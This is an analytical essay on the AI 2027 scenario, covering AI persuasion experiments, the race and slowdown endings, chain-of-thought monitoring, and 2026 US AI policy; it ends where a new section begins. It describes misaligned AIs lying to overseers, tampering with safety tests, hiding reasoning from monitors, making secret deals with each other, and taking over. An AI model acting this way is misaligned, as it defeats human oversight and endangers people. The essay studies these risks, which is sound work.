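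The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AIs did. Forty-three of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised with the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The AIs still outperformed them by 4.1 points.

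The AIs' advantage came from speed and volume. An AI's reply averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AIs to human speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that also found factual detail to be effective, though their results differ on whether tailoring a message to its reader helps.

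Agent-5 influences the committee in a similar way, by producing evidence and arguments faster than anyone can examine them. This suggests that a committee might remove much of the advantage with a simple precaution, accepting only short memos and taking a day to check each one.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

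Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable either. Officials in the scenario talk to Agent-5 every day, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. The human persuaders they tested were also all strangers to the participants, and they note that people may listen more to someone they know and trust. A senator's longtime aides could argue against Agent-5, but in the story they use it too.

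### How fast the robot economy could grow

AI 2027 compares the building of the robot economy to the Second World War, when the United States converted car factories to make planes and tanks and diverted raw materials from consumer goods to weapons. It estimates that superintelligences could direct a similar conversion about five times as fast, completing three years of wartime work in about seven months. Existing factories first make robots, the robots help to build better factories, and those factories make better robots.

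If the zones had to supply everything themselves, their economy would double in about a year. It doubles faster than that because they can also buy materials and equipment from the human economy. AI 2027 supports the one-year figure with a rough calculation about Tesla's factory in Shanghai. The factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, and probably weighs well under a million tons itself, so it produces more than its own weight every year. But a car factory buys its steel, chips and machine tools from other companies. A self-sufficient robot economy would also have to reproduce the mines, steelworks and chip plants, which would take longer. On the other hand, some plants and insects double in weeks, which AI 2027 takes as a sign that advanced robots could double in far less than a year.

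AI 2027 says growth in its scenario speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 32 times. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, so this implies a doubling time of about seven and a half months. The table starts from a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and shows what different doubling times would produce by the attack 18 months later.

| Doubling time | Robots made per month in mid-2030 | Total made since the end of 2028 |
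|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.8 million | 32 million |
| 7.5 months | 5.3 million | 46 million |
| 3 months | 64 million | 270 million |

With a doubling time of seven and a half months, the robot economy would grow only about fivefold in this period. Yet in the story it fills the first zones, new ones around the world and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. Unless the first zones were already enormous, that requires a doubling time closer to three months, a much bolder assumption than one year. The takeover requires less growth, because even 32 million robots under one command would outnumber any army.

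### Whether defenders would get stronger too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts most of the story for the sake of argument but disputes its last step. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that a civilisation capable of this should be able to protect itself against disease.

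He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne infections fourfold, immediate detection threefold, and a modest boost to people's immune systems 1.5-fold. Together these could cut it 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. To deter a hostile AI, such measures would only have to make an attack likely to fail in part, because an AI that already held a strong position might then not risk one. He does not expect them to give humans a clean victory over it.

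Buterin is similarly hopeful about hacking and persuasion. Developers with AIs that are very good at finding flaws can fix their software before releasing it. Officials could check what Agent-5 tells them with their own AI advisers, which would be slightly less intelligent but loyal to them. He adds the conditions that Consensus-1 must not control every country's physical security, be able to hack all the defences at once, or dominate public debate so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

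Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay with his own replies. He agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, and that real events would probably be messier than the story. But he asked who would build the defences, since in the race ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He imagined OpenBrain and DeepCent absorbing or crushing their competitors in 2028, so that nearly all new technology comes from AIs with the wrong goals. Those AIs could cure cancer without developing anything that would protect people from them.

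Tom Davidson, whose work on AI progress informed the scenario's takeoff forecast, thought that such sabotage might expose the AIs. OpenBrain could ask human experts and its AI separately for the 50 most promising defensive projects, and would have reason to be suspicious if the AI left out a very good one. Kokotajlo doubted that this would persuade enough people. The AI could fund plenty of impressive projects and neglect the few that mattered, and employees would disagree about whether this was malice or a difference of opinion. Davidson's test is worth running because it takes so little effort, but it works only if OpenBrain's leaders already have some doubts about their AI.

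They also disagreed about how much a lead matters. Kokotajlo fears that a loyal AI six months behind would lose. Davidson thinks six months is a short time when factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin explained that the value of a lead depends on how fast the AIs' power grows. If two AIs both double their power every year, one with a six-month lead stays about 1.4 times as powerful as the other. If growth accelerates until both double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as powerful. A six-month lead could therefore be decisive in AI research but only a modest advantage in building factories.

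Kokotajlo said he would feel more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even while AI was automating research. He and Lifland estimate that the actual gap was smaller than that in early 2026. The race ending therefore requires the gap to widen, the companies to merge, or every one of them to build a misaligned AI. Kokotajlo considers the last of these likely because he expects that making an AI safe would delay a company by more than three months.

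### Whether the AIs would side with each other

Having several misaligned AIs would not protect people if the AIs made a deal with each other, as Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI do in AI 2027. The two AIs design Consensus-1 together to carry out their compromise, and it gradually takes over both sides' computers. If one of them broke the agreement when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own computers that already ran Consensus-1, as well as the whole of the other side. Neither AI has to trust the other, but both must be able to verify what goals Consensus-1 has. The deal therefore requires the AIs to have already solved the problem Agent-4 faced with Agent-5, which was how to give a successor the intended goals.

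Davidson asked why an AI would not make a deal with humans instead, exposing the other AIs in return for a reward. He argued that courts and laws make human promises more credible than those of an AI that is plotting to break the law, that a few people could make the offer, and that an AI with modest wants might not ask for much. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, replied that humans were unlikely to offer an ambitious AI enough and might be unable to tell which of several much cleverer AIs was telling the truth. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to pursue useful deals and that humans might well not be.

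In the race ending, humans never make their AIs an offer, because they think the AIs are already on their side. An offer would be most useful early, while people can still switch the AIs off.

### How likely the authors think it is

*AI 2027* gives no probability for this ending or for human extinction. The authors find it the more plausible of the two endings, but they say they are not particularly attached to it, and they explored many other branches. In the discussion with Buterin, Kokotajlo says that if the first superintelligence is misaligned and both its company and the government trust it, the situation is "pretty grim for humanity", whether or not the takeover looks like the one in the story.

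The race ending happens as written only if Agent-4 controls its successor, officials trust Agent-5, factories multiply quickly, the two AIs reach a deal, and human defences fail. If each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 33%. But that figure covers only this particular route. If the factories grew more slowly, Agent-5 could wait longer, and if the deal collapsed, humans might be caught in a war between two AIs that did not care about them. Humans would have a much better chance if officials distrusted Agent-5 while they could still switch it off, or if someone else had an AI of similar strength that was loyal to people.

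## The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain abandons Agent-4 and builds new models that reason in readable English. By April 2028 it has a superintelligence with the intended goals. This caution delays superintelligence by only about four months compared with the race ending, where it arrives in December 2027.

### How OpenBrain catches Agent-4 lying

After the vote, OpenBrain locks the memory that all of Agent-4's copies share before it switches Agent-4 off. The half a million copies, which could previously exchange thoughts directly, now have to send each other English messages over the company's chat program. They can no longer coordinate easily, and they have to invent new lies to keep up the ones Agent-4 told earlier. Weaker models are fast enough to read every message, so the alignment team uses them to find the lies, then trains a lie detector on what they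 find. OpenBrain already had lie detectors, but it had ignored them because they gave so many false alarms.

OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise and makes groupthink less likely. The team isolates frozen copies of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and asks each the same questions about its research. All the copies give the same excuse, that the work is too complicated for humans to understand. When the researchers, who are experts in interpretability, press for details, the copies begin to contradict one another. The team learns that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how neural networks function inside, and that it hid this so that it could build its own goals into its successor. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models such as Agent-3.

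This is one of the more believable parts of the ending, because the researchers only have to compare answers, without reading neuralese. It could still fail, since copies of the same model reason similarly and might independently tell the same lie about a detail, just as they give the same excuse.

The ending also assumes that Agent-4 does not resist, although it runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity when the committee votes. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a variation on the scenario by Steven Veld, drops this assumption and gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind. Lifland said on AXRP that an AI in Veld's story deliberately lets China steal it, which gives it another place to run, with plenty of chips.

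### From Safer-1 to Safer-4

OpenBrain's researchers explore dozens of ideas for a safer model and put the most resources into readable reasoning. They build Safer-1 on Agent-2's early training and remove the neuralese. They also avoid rewarding the model for thoughts that look nice, since that would teach it to hide thoughts that don't. Paraphrasers reword the model's reasoning, which makes it harder to hide a code in the choice of words. For large tasks, separate copies of the model make the plan, explain it and carry it out.

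Safer-1 is still misaligned, because OpenBrain trains it in much the same environment as Agent-4. But any serious plotting would show in its thoughts, so it has little choice but to do its work. Because of this transparency, Safer-1 makes AI research only 20 times faster, whereas Agent-4 could make it 70 times faster.

| Model | Date in the story | Who can follow its reasoning | Aligned | Capability |
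|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | Autumn 2027 | Humans | No | 20x progress multiplier |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Humans | Yes | About that of Agent-4 in October |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | Safer-2 | Yes | 200x progress multiplier |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Earlier models, at best | Yes, but nobody is sure | Superintelligence |

To get from Safer-1 to Safer-2, the researchers try many training methods. After each one they read the resulting model's thoughts, compare them with the Spec, and see which goals and principles the model has failed to take on. Then they change the training and try again. An appendix lists some of what the successful method might include:

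- During parts of the training, the developers limit what the model knows about its own situation, so that it is less able to fake good behaviour.
- Copies of the model debate one another, so that a false claim is more likely to meet an objection.
- The developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, and build deliberately misaligned models to test their methods on.
- They spend perhaps 40% of the computing power for training on alignment, instead of 1%.

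OpenBrain then returns to a more powerful design, similar to Agent-4's. Humans cannot follow Safer-3's reasoning, but Safer-2 can, and the humans trust Safer-2. Safer-3 then helps design Safer-4, and the plan is to continue this chain indefinitely.

The chain has a weak point at its start. According to a footnote, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, again relying on an AI it knows to be hostile. It does so because research now moves too fast for humans to keep up without help, and because it thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control. This gives Agent-4 a chance to shape its successor, as it had been planning to do. Readable reasoning offers some protection, since goals that Agent-4 had planted might show up in Safer-1's thoughts.

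### How OpenBrain pays for the delay

OpenBrain spends October building a model less capable than the one it had in September, while DeepCent advances quickly. By December, the two companies' AIs are about equally capable, so the slowdown has erased OpenBrain's two-month lead.

The President makes up for this by getting OpenBrain more chips. He uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain and make them sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, and its advantage over DeepCent grows from twofold to fivefold. The rest of America's chips are scattered or hard to secure. The companies accept token payments and do not sue, and in return their leaders join the project. These leaders also sit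 on the enlarged Oversight Committee, whose members now command the AIs.

In the scenario, OpenBrain slows down before the merger, which works because its American rivals are months behind. In reality, the leading companies are much closer together, so one that gave up a month's progress could fall behind a domestic competitor before the government intervened. The government would probably have to merge the companies first or make them all slow down together.

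By February, Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200, against 150 for DeepCent's model, and American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%. Even so, OpenBrain's lead grows slowly. Each month it makes 50 more months of ordinary progress than DeepCent, but DeepCent can make that much progress in ten days.

Safer-3 can also describe how to make an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. When asked for advice, it gives three options: do nothing and let China overtake the US, race as hard as possible, or make a deal. It thinks more time would reduce the remaining risk of losing control of later models. The President still chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose". By then, the slowdown has lasted about four months.

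In April, some of OpenBrain's alignment researchers beg for more time with Safer-4 but do not get it. They have tests and a detailed argument that the model is safe, though AIs wrote most of both. If Safer-4 is misaligned, the researchers will not find out until it is too late. They are in almost the same position as the officials who trust Agent-5 in the race ending, except that the AIs they rely on come from a model whose thoughts people could read.

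### The treaty of July 2028

The two countries have a chance to stop much earlier. In December 2027 China wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if it cannot get an agreement. Both have been working on ways to check that the other is complying. The simplest is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. Each side would probably hide a few datacentres, but a country with 5% of its former computing power could do research only about 5% as fast. Over the years, though, the country that was better at hiding chips would gain an advantage. A cheaper option is to seal the chips in tamper-resistant boxes with devices that report what they are doing. But neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither trusts the technology enough, so they do nothing.

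By June 2028 DeepCent's latest model, DeepCent-2, is superhuman and misaligned. China knew about the trouble with Agent-4 and suspected its own AI, but chose an alignment method that would not slow DeepCent down. The Americans offer a set of tests designed by Safer-4. China has older models run the tests, and these models report that DeepCent-2 is aligned. DeepCent-2 may well have tampered with the tests, since it effectively runs security in China's datacentres.

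In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits it cares nothing for China, and asks what it can get for betraying the country. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will control most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 would let America overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more. They also write a decoy treaty for the public that gives both countries almost everything they want. Consensus-1, which the two AIs design together, enforces both the public treaty and the secret deal. Both countries then start to replace their chips with new ones that can run only AIs that obey the treaty.

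| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in October 2027 | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| OpenBrain's new model in late 2027 | Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 | Safer-1, misaligned but readable |
| Lead over DeepCent in late 2027 | Three months | None |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Goals of the American AI | Make the world safe for Agent-4 | Those its developers intended |
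| Goals of the Chinese AI | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Treaty | 2029 | July 2028 |
| Who knows about the secret deal | Only the AIs | The AIs and the White House |
| What Consensus-1 does | Pursues a compromise between two misaligned AIs | Enforces a deal between an aligned AI and a misaligned one |
| 2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone | A bloodless coup ends Communist rule in China, and people begin to settle the solar system |

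Most of the dangerous steps are the same in both endings. Officials rely on a superintelligence for advice, both countries build robot armies, and the AIs negotiate in secret. Humanity survives in the slowdown ending because Safer-4 is aligned and reports the secret deal accurately to the White House. But the White House has only Safer-4's word for this. A misaligned Safer-4 could have presented an equally reassuring treaty, so officials cannot tell from the treaty whether Safer-4 is aligned. Even this happier ending leaves a misaligned AI with a share of space.

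*AI 2027 Response* doubts that two AIs could build something like Consensus-1. They would have to solve alignment and combine two sets of values, which may be too entangled with the rest of each network to extract. They would also need time to verify the result, and their human overseers might grow suspicious in the meantime. The objection is stronger against the race ending, where Consensus-1 inherits both AIs' values, than against the slowdown ending, where it has to enforce an agreement. *AI 2027* argues that anyone who can align a superintelligence to a Spec can align one to a treaty. The verification problem applies to both endings, though.

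### Whether reasoning would stay readable

OpenBrain can correct Safer-2's goals only if the thoughts that its researchers read determine what the model does. Research from 2025 supports using readable reasoning as a safety method but also shows how easily developers could ruin it.

The OpenAI researchers who caught models writing "let's hack" detected far more cheating by monitoring a model's reasoning than by monitoring its actions alone. When they penalised a model for thoughts about cheating, it learned to leave those thoughts out and often kept cheating. This supports OpenBrain's rule against training a model's thoughts to look nice.

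Models can also leave things out without any such penalty. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. But a hint is easy to use without writing anything down, while a long plot against a company would take many steps. A model that has to write down its intermediate results would find it much harder to keep such a plot out of its reasoning.

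In July 2025 researchers from several leading companies and universities described readable reasoning as a valuable but fragile opportunity, and urged developers to preserve it. It has already helped in a real emergency, because METR could examine the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But in September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. This is a bad sign for the slowdown ending, because a company may gradually lose the ability to read its models' reasoning without deciding to adopt neuralese. Returning to readable reasoning could then slow the company down even more than the drop from 70x to 20x.

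OpenBrain's way of finding Safer-2 could still select a misaligned model whose thoughts look clean. Its researchers never penalise a bad thought directly, but they do reject training methods that produce models with bad thoughts. Suppose they try 100 methods, of which 10 work, and one in ten of the misaligned models has clean-looking thoughts. The researchers would then see 19 clean models, 10 aligned and 9 misaligned, so a clean model would have about a 53% chance of being aligned. If only one misaligned model in a hundred looked clean, that chance would rise to about 92%. The method's reliability therefore depends on how often misaligned models look clean, which the researchers would find very hard to measure.

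A reply in a question session on Astral Codex Ten similarly describes training a model against tools that read its internal activity as a really bad idea at current levels of understanding, though possibly fine with much better tools.

### Whether a few months would be enough

OpenBrain has Safer-2 about three months after the vote. AI 2027 estimates that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do this work. It goes faster in the scenario because AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding. If they make algorithmic progress 20 times faster, November and December bring 40 months of progress at the ordinary pace. Alignment research may not speed up as much, because it is harder to tell whether an answer is right. Most of the labour also comes from Safer-1, which is misaligned, so people have to check its work at human speed.

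Each handover from one model to the next also adds risk. If each model had a 95% chance of passing on the right goals, those goals would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten handovers. An aligned model could improve these odds by warning people when it was unsure of its successor. Safer-3 does something like this when it recommends more time, but the President races anyway.

*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a mostly admiring review on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, calls the race ending the only realistic path of the two and finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. That phrase is fair, since the slowdown requires OpenBrain to catch Agent-4, Agent-4 to submit, the thoughts of its replacements to be honest, and the first serious attempt at alignment to work within months.

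In an appendix, the authors write that the slowdown ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions and shows how people might "muddle through" with luck, hard work and good people winning power struggles. They do not recommend it as a plan, but they think many people, including those at Anthropic and OpenAI, are aiming for something like it.

AI 2027 gives no probability that alignment would succeed in this branch. Lifland said on AXRP that he was generally confused about how likely alignment was to go well, and that the team assumed misalignment mainly because that was its median view from the start. He has tried a simple model in which the chance of success depends on how much computing power a company devotes to alignment and how good its leaders' decisions are. But he does not think such a model is very useful until someone can estimate how strongly a given kind of training shapes an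 AI's goals. He considers the specific techniques in the story plausible examples but is not confident that any of them would be the one that worked.

The authors' later work also suggests they consider a few months far too short. Their July 2026 plan would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

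## Who holds power in the slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee controls Safer-4's Spec. If OpenBrain has really aligned Safer-4, the model follows that Spec, so the committee controls a superintelligence. After OpenBrain absorbs its American rivals in November 2027, the committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Americans elected the President, but not to command a superintelligence, and the executives are unelected.

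### The committee's rules

The old Spec is vague about whose orders come first, though it seems to put OpenBrain's leaders at the top. The committee settles this by ranking its own formally approved orders above those of any single project leader, and a leader's orders above those of anyone else on the project. The full committee must approve changes to the Spec. The Spec also forbids the AIs to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future models.

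These rules mainly protect the members from one another. Neither the chief executive nor the President can openly make the AIs loyal to himself. People outside the committee get much less protection, because no court or legislature has to approve a change. For example, Agent-1's Spec included the rule "don't break the law", but a committee that can rewrite the Spec can remove such a rule.

It is also unclear how many members have to agree. If sign-off must be unanimous, any one member can block a bad change, but also any new limit on the committee's power. If a majority is enough, as it was in the vote on Agent-4, 6 to 11 people can decide a superintelligence's goals. Officials make up between a third and two thirds of the committee. A President can usually dismiss senior officials who defy him, so he might control the committee alone if enough of its members are officials.

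A second rule lets every member, along with their staff and AI assistants, read the logs of all conversations with the models. If a member asked an AI for help plotting against the others, the others could find the request in the logs. Customers' conversations are exempt for privacy, but this exemption hardly matters at first because customers do not have the most powerful models.

The logs are a good defence against a single plotter, but they can't stop a plot that most of the members join, and nobody outside the project can read them. They also soon become too long for people to check. By February 2028, 400,000 copies of Safer-3 are working at 75 times human speed, so they do as much thinking as 30 million people. Members would need AI assistants to search the logs, and if the assistants ran on the same model, a hidden loyalty in that model could corrupt the search.

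The third rule concerns the 2028 presidential election. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the committee's members support different candidates. Some argue that the sitting government should be able to ask which policies people want, since good answers would also benefit the public. Others reply that the same argument applies to the government's opponents. The committee settles on equal access for both major parties, which protects the opposition candidate but excludes smaller parties. It chooses this rule partly out of idealism and partly because someone might blow the whistle on a less fair one.

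Equal access still leaves the government with large advantages. The Vice President trails badly in March and leads by five points in September, after the administration releases more information, slows the arms build-up and signs a treaty with China. Voters credit him with a peace that Safer-4 negotiated, and they do not know the published treaty is a decoy. The smaller version of Safer-4 released to the public in May also has secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. This helps the party that pushed AI forward, even if the model never mentions the election.

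### What the public is not told or asked

| Date in the story | What people see | What they do not know or decide |
|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | The Vice President campaigns on having prevented a dangerous superintelligence | OpenBrain will have a superintelligence the next month |
| May 2028 | A superhuman AI that anyone can use | Its instructions to make them like AI more |
| July 2028 | A peace treaty with China | The secret deal behind it, which divides up the resources of space |
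| September 2028 | The Vice President alludes to a committee of security experts and technocrats | How that committee works |
| 2029 | An AI adviser on their phones that tries to be honest | Which topics it will not be honest about, and how far the government's surveillance goes |
| 2030 | Protests in China lead to a bloodless coup and elections | The two countries' AIs had planned it for years |

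During the campaign, the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI instead of an unelected committee. The Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow, which mostly satisfies the public. He has a point, because algorithms now improve as much in a month as they ordinarily would in years. But the treaty has already reduced the danger of war by then, so speed matters less than it did in the spring. Congress could also share control without approving every decision, by choosing some of the committee's members or passing a law on what the Spec may never contain.

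In March 2028 the committee's members ask Safer-3 whether they could rewrite the Spec to balance everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans. They also wonder whether there should be safeguards against the committee becoming too power-hungry. They mostly put these questions aside because they have more pressing matters.

People outside the group that controls the AIs have less and less power to demand answers. Governments have always needed people to pay taxes, work and fight. By 2029, AIs and robots are on course to do almost everything, AI companies will soon provide almost all government revenue, and the armed forces have had first claim on the new robots. AI 2027 compares this to a poor country that lives off its oil fields. The government pays a generous basic income but no longer depends on the people who receive it. Even the trillionaires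 rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs".

The surveillance system is mostly used against real crime, and the AI's skill at public relations softens a lot of dissent. Abroad, events similar to the coup in China remove other governments, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control. The roughly 96% of people who live outside the United States had no say in who would command Safer-4.

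### Hidden loyalties

Someone could also take control without the rest of the committee noticing. A few executives and members of the security team could secretly add instructions to the Spec that make the AIs loyal to them. The AIs would keep obeying the company and the government and passing their tests. Officials, companies and the armed forces would come to rely on them, and by the time the AIs acted for the people who had added the instructions, it might be too late to remove the AIs.

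In the story, the people who consider taking over the world don't think of themselves as plotting to do so. An executive tells himself that he must act before the President makes the AIs personally loyal to the President. The President tells himself that nobody voted for the executive. Each man's fear of the other gives him a reason to move first. AI 2027 notes that such fears are old and quotes an email to Elon Musk and Sam Altman in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned against a structure where "you could become a dictator if you chose to".

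Nobody in the story goes through with it. Some of those who could are decent people. Others worry that their allies would lose their nerve or that the AIs would betray them, and they do not want to deceive the alignment team while it is trying to save their lives. A hidden loyalty would also be much easier to spot now that the AIs' reasoning is readable again. The most power-hungry decide to wait for a better opportunity.

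Conspirators' chances of seizing power improve over time, because humans can no longer follow Safer-3's reasoning and AIs write most of the tests for Safer-4. If alignment works, conspirators also have less reason to fear that the AIs will betray them. Solving alignment could therefore make a power grab more likely, unless the Spec requires the AIs to refuse to help anyone, including the committee, seize power.

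Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published 12 days after the scenario. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to do this. The Oversight Committee includes members of at least the first two groups.

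The report describes three dangers, and the slowdown ending contains versions of all of them:

- Leaders could replace people with AIs that are loyal only to them. A coup normally needs many human supporters, any of whom can refuse. Robot soldiers would remove this obstacle, and the United States is building a robot army by May 2028.
- AIs could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could be the only ones with access to AIs that are superhuman at hacking, persuasion, strategy or designing weapons. The open logs make it harder for one member to exploit this, but the committee as a whole has that access.

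Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, which OpenBrain's merger with its rivals makes very hard. The merger gives OpenBrain the chips it needs to stay ahead of China, but it also shuts down the American projects that could have supplied an independent AI to check OpenBrain's AI.

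### Whether it deserves to be called a good ending

A reader could fairly object that the slowdown ending presents an oligarchy as a happy outcome. A small group rules through an AI that manipulates the public, watches everyone and overthrows foreign governments, yet AI 2027 calls the coup in China "magnificently orchestrated" and ends with rockets taking off and a new age beginning.

AI 2027 does not recommend the slowdown ending, and an appendix lists "concentration of power issues" among the problems the ending starts with. It also says that most people in this world would end up much better off than they expected to be in 2025.

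AI 2027 has a good defence against the charge that it recommends rule by committee. The story draws attention to the secrecy and the hidden instructions, and a forecaster has to be able to describe a bad government without approving of it. Almost anyone would also prefer the slowdown ending to extinction.

Many of the abuses do nothing to prevent extinction, so the comparison with extinction does not excuse them. OpenBrain has to keep its weights secret from China, but it could tell Americans that their AI has instructions to change their opinions. The committee could also publish its membership and voting rules without slowing its research.

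The ending is also doubtful as a forecast, because it requires the committee to restrain itself for as long as it holds power. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that some of its members seize complete control. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The real chance could be far lower, especially if the committee set firm limits on itself early. In the story, the committee puts off discussing such limits, so most people's comfort depends on the continued goodwill of rulers who do not need them. "AI 2027" admits that the technical side of this ending takes luck, and the political side seems to need at least as much.

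### The Defense Production Act in 2026

The committee expands through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law from the Korean War. In February 2026 the real US government threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company a Friday deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its models or lose its contract. His officials warned that they might also declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Act, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Joel Dodge, an industrial policy expert at Vanderbilt, told AP that no government had ever used the Act to force a company to make a product the company considered unsafe.

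Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to Republic World's *Why Trump-Anthropic Row Puts US' Defense Production Act In Spotlight?* (2026). In June, a reporter asked Trump whether he would use the Act to increase control over AI developers. He said he would consider it but was not sure he would have to, according to TASS's *Трамп допустил использование госконтроля над разработчиками ИИ*. There is no public sign that he has used it this way since. Joe Biden is the only President known to have applied the Act to AI companies. He used it in a 2023 order, which Trump repealed, to make them share safety test results.

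The scenario's use of the Act to merge OpenBrain with its rivals goes much further. According to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic*, the real law lets a government put its own orders first if it pays, but does not normally let it seize a company, and companies can challenge it in court. *AI 2027* seems to account for this, since its merger works only because the companies' leaders agree to it. The dispute of February 2026 shows that a real company might not agree.

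Anthropic had insisted that the government not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The slowdown ending has a superintelligent surveillance system and a robot army. A separate company can refuse to help build such systems, even if it loses its government business, but after the merger an executive who objects has one vote on a committee.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

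On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page, voluntary accord commits each company to four layers of control: technical controls on the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

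Officials and the companies added deadlines on 3 December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of 2026. They aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by that date.

The accord leaves each company in charge of its own models, so it creates nothing like the Oversight Committee. It gives outsiders a small role that they lack in the story, but it has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Its controls focus on hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that access systems without authorization. An auditor could look for a hidden loyalty to a company's own chief executive, but none of the four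 layers specifically requires that check.

The Super Intelligence Force seems more like the scenario's committee. According to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026), Trump announced it on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, they report to the President and his chief of staff and had 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

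A State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said the Force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force had told AI companies by mid-October to report such incidents. This could give the government earlier warning of a model like Agent-4. But the Force has no executives among its leaders and does not command any company's models, so it has far less power than the committee in the story.

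In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. The new task force is meant to stop foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its work covers some threats from inside the country, but its leaders answer to the Attorney General, so they would be poorly placed to investigate a President who wanted AIs loyal to himself.

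Congress is better placed to do that. Engadget expects the Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 to investigate the AI companies' dealings with the administration. The new Congress takes office nine months before October 2027, when legislators in the story send out subpoenas. By then, Agent-4 already exists and the White House is setting up the committee. Congress will probably have to ask for the information it needs, because under the accord the auditors report to the companies' boards and the Force reports to the President.

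## How the media, governments and AI companies received it

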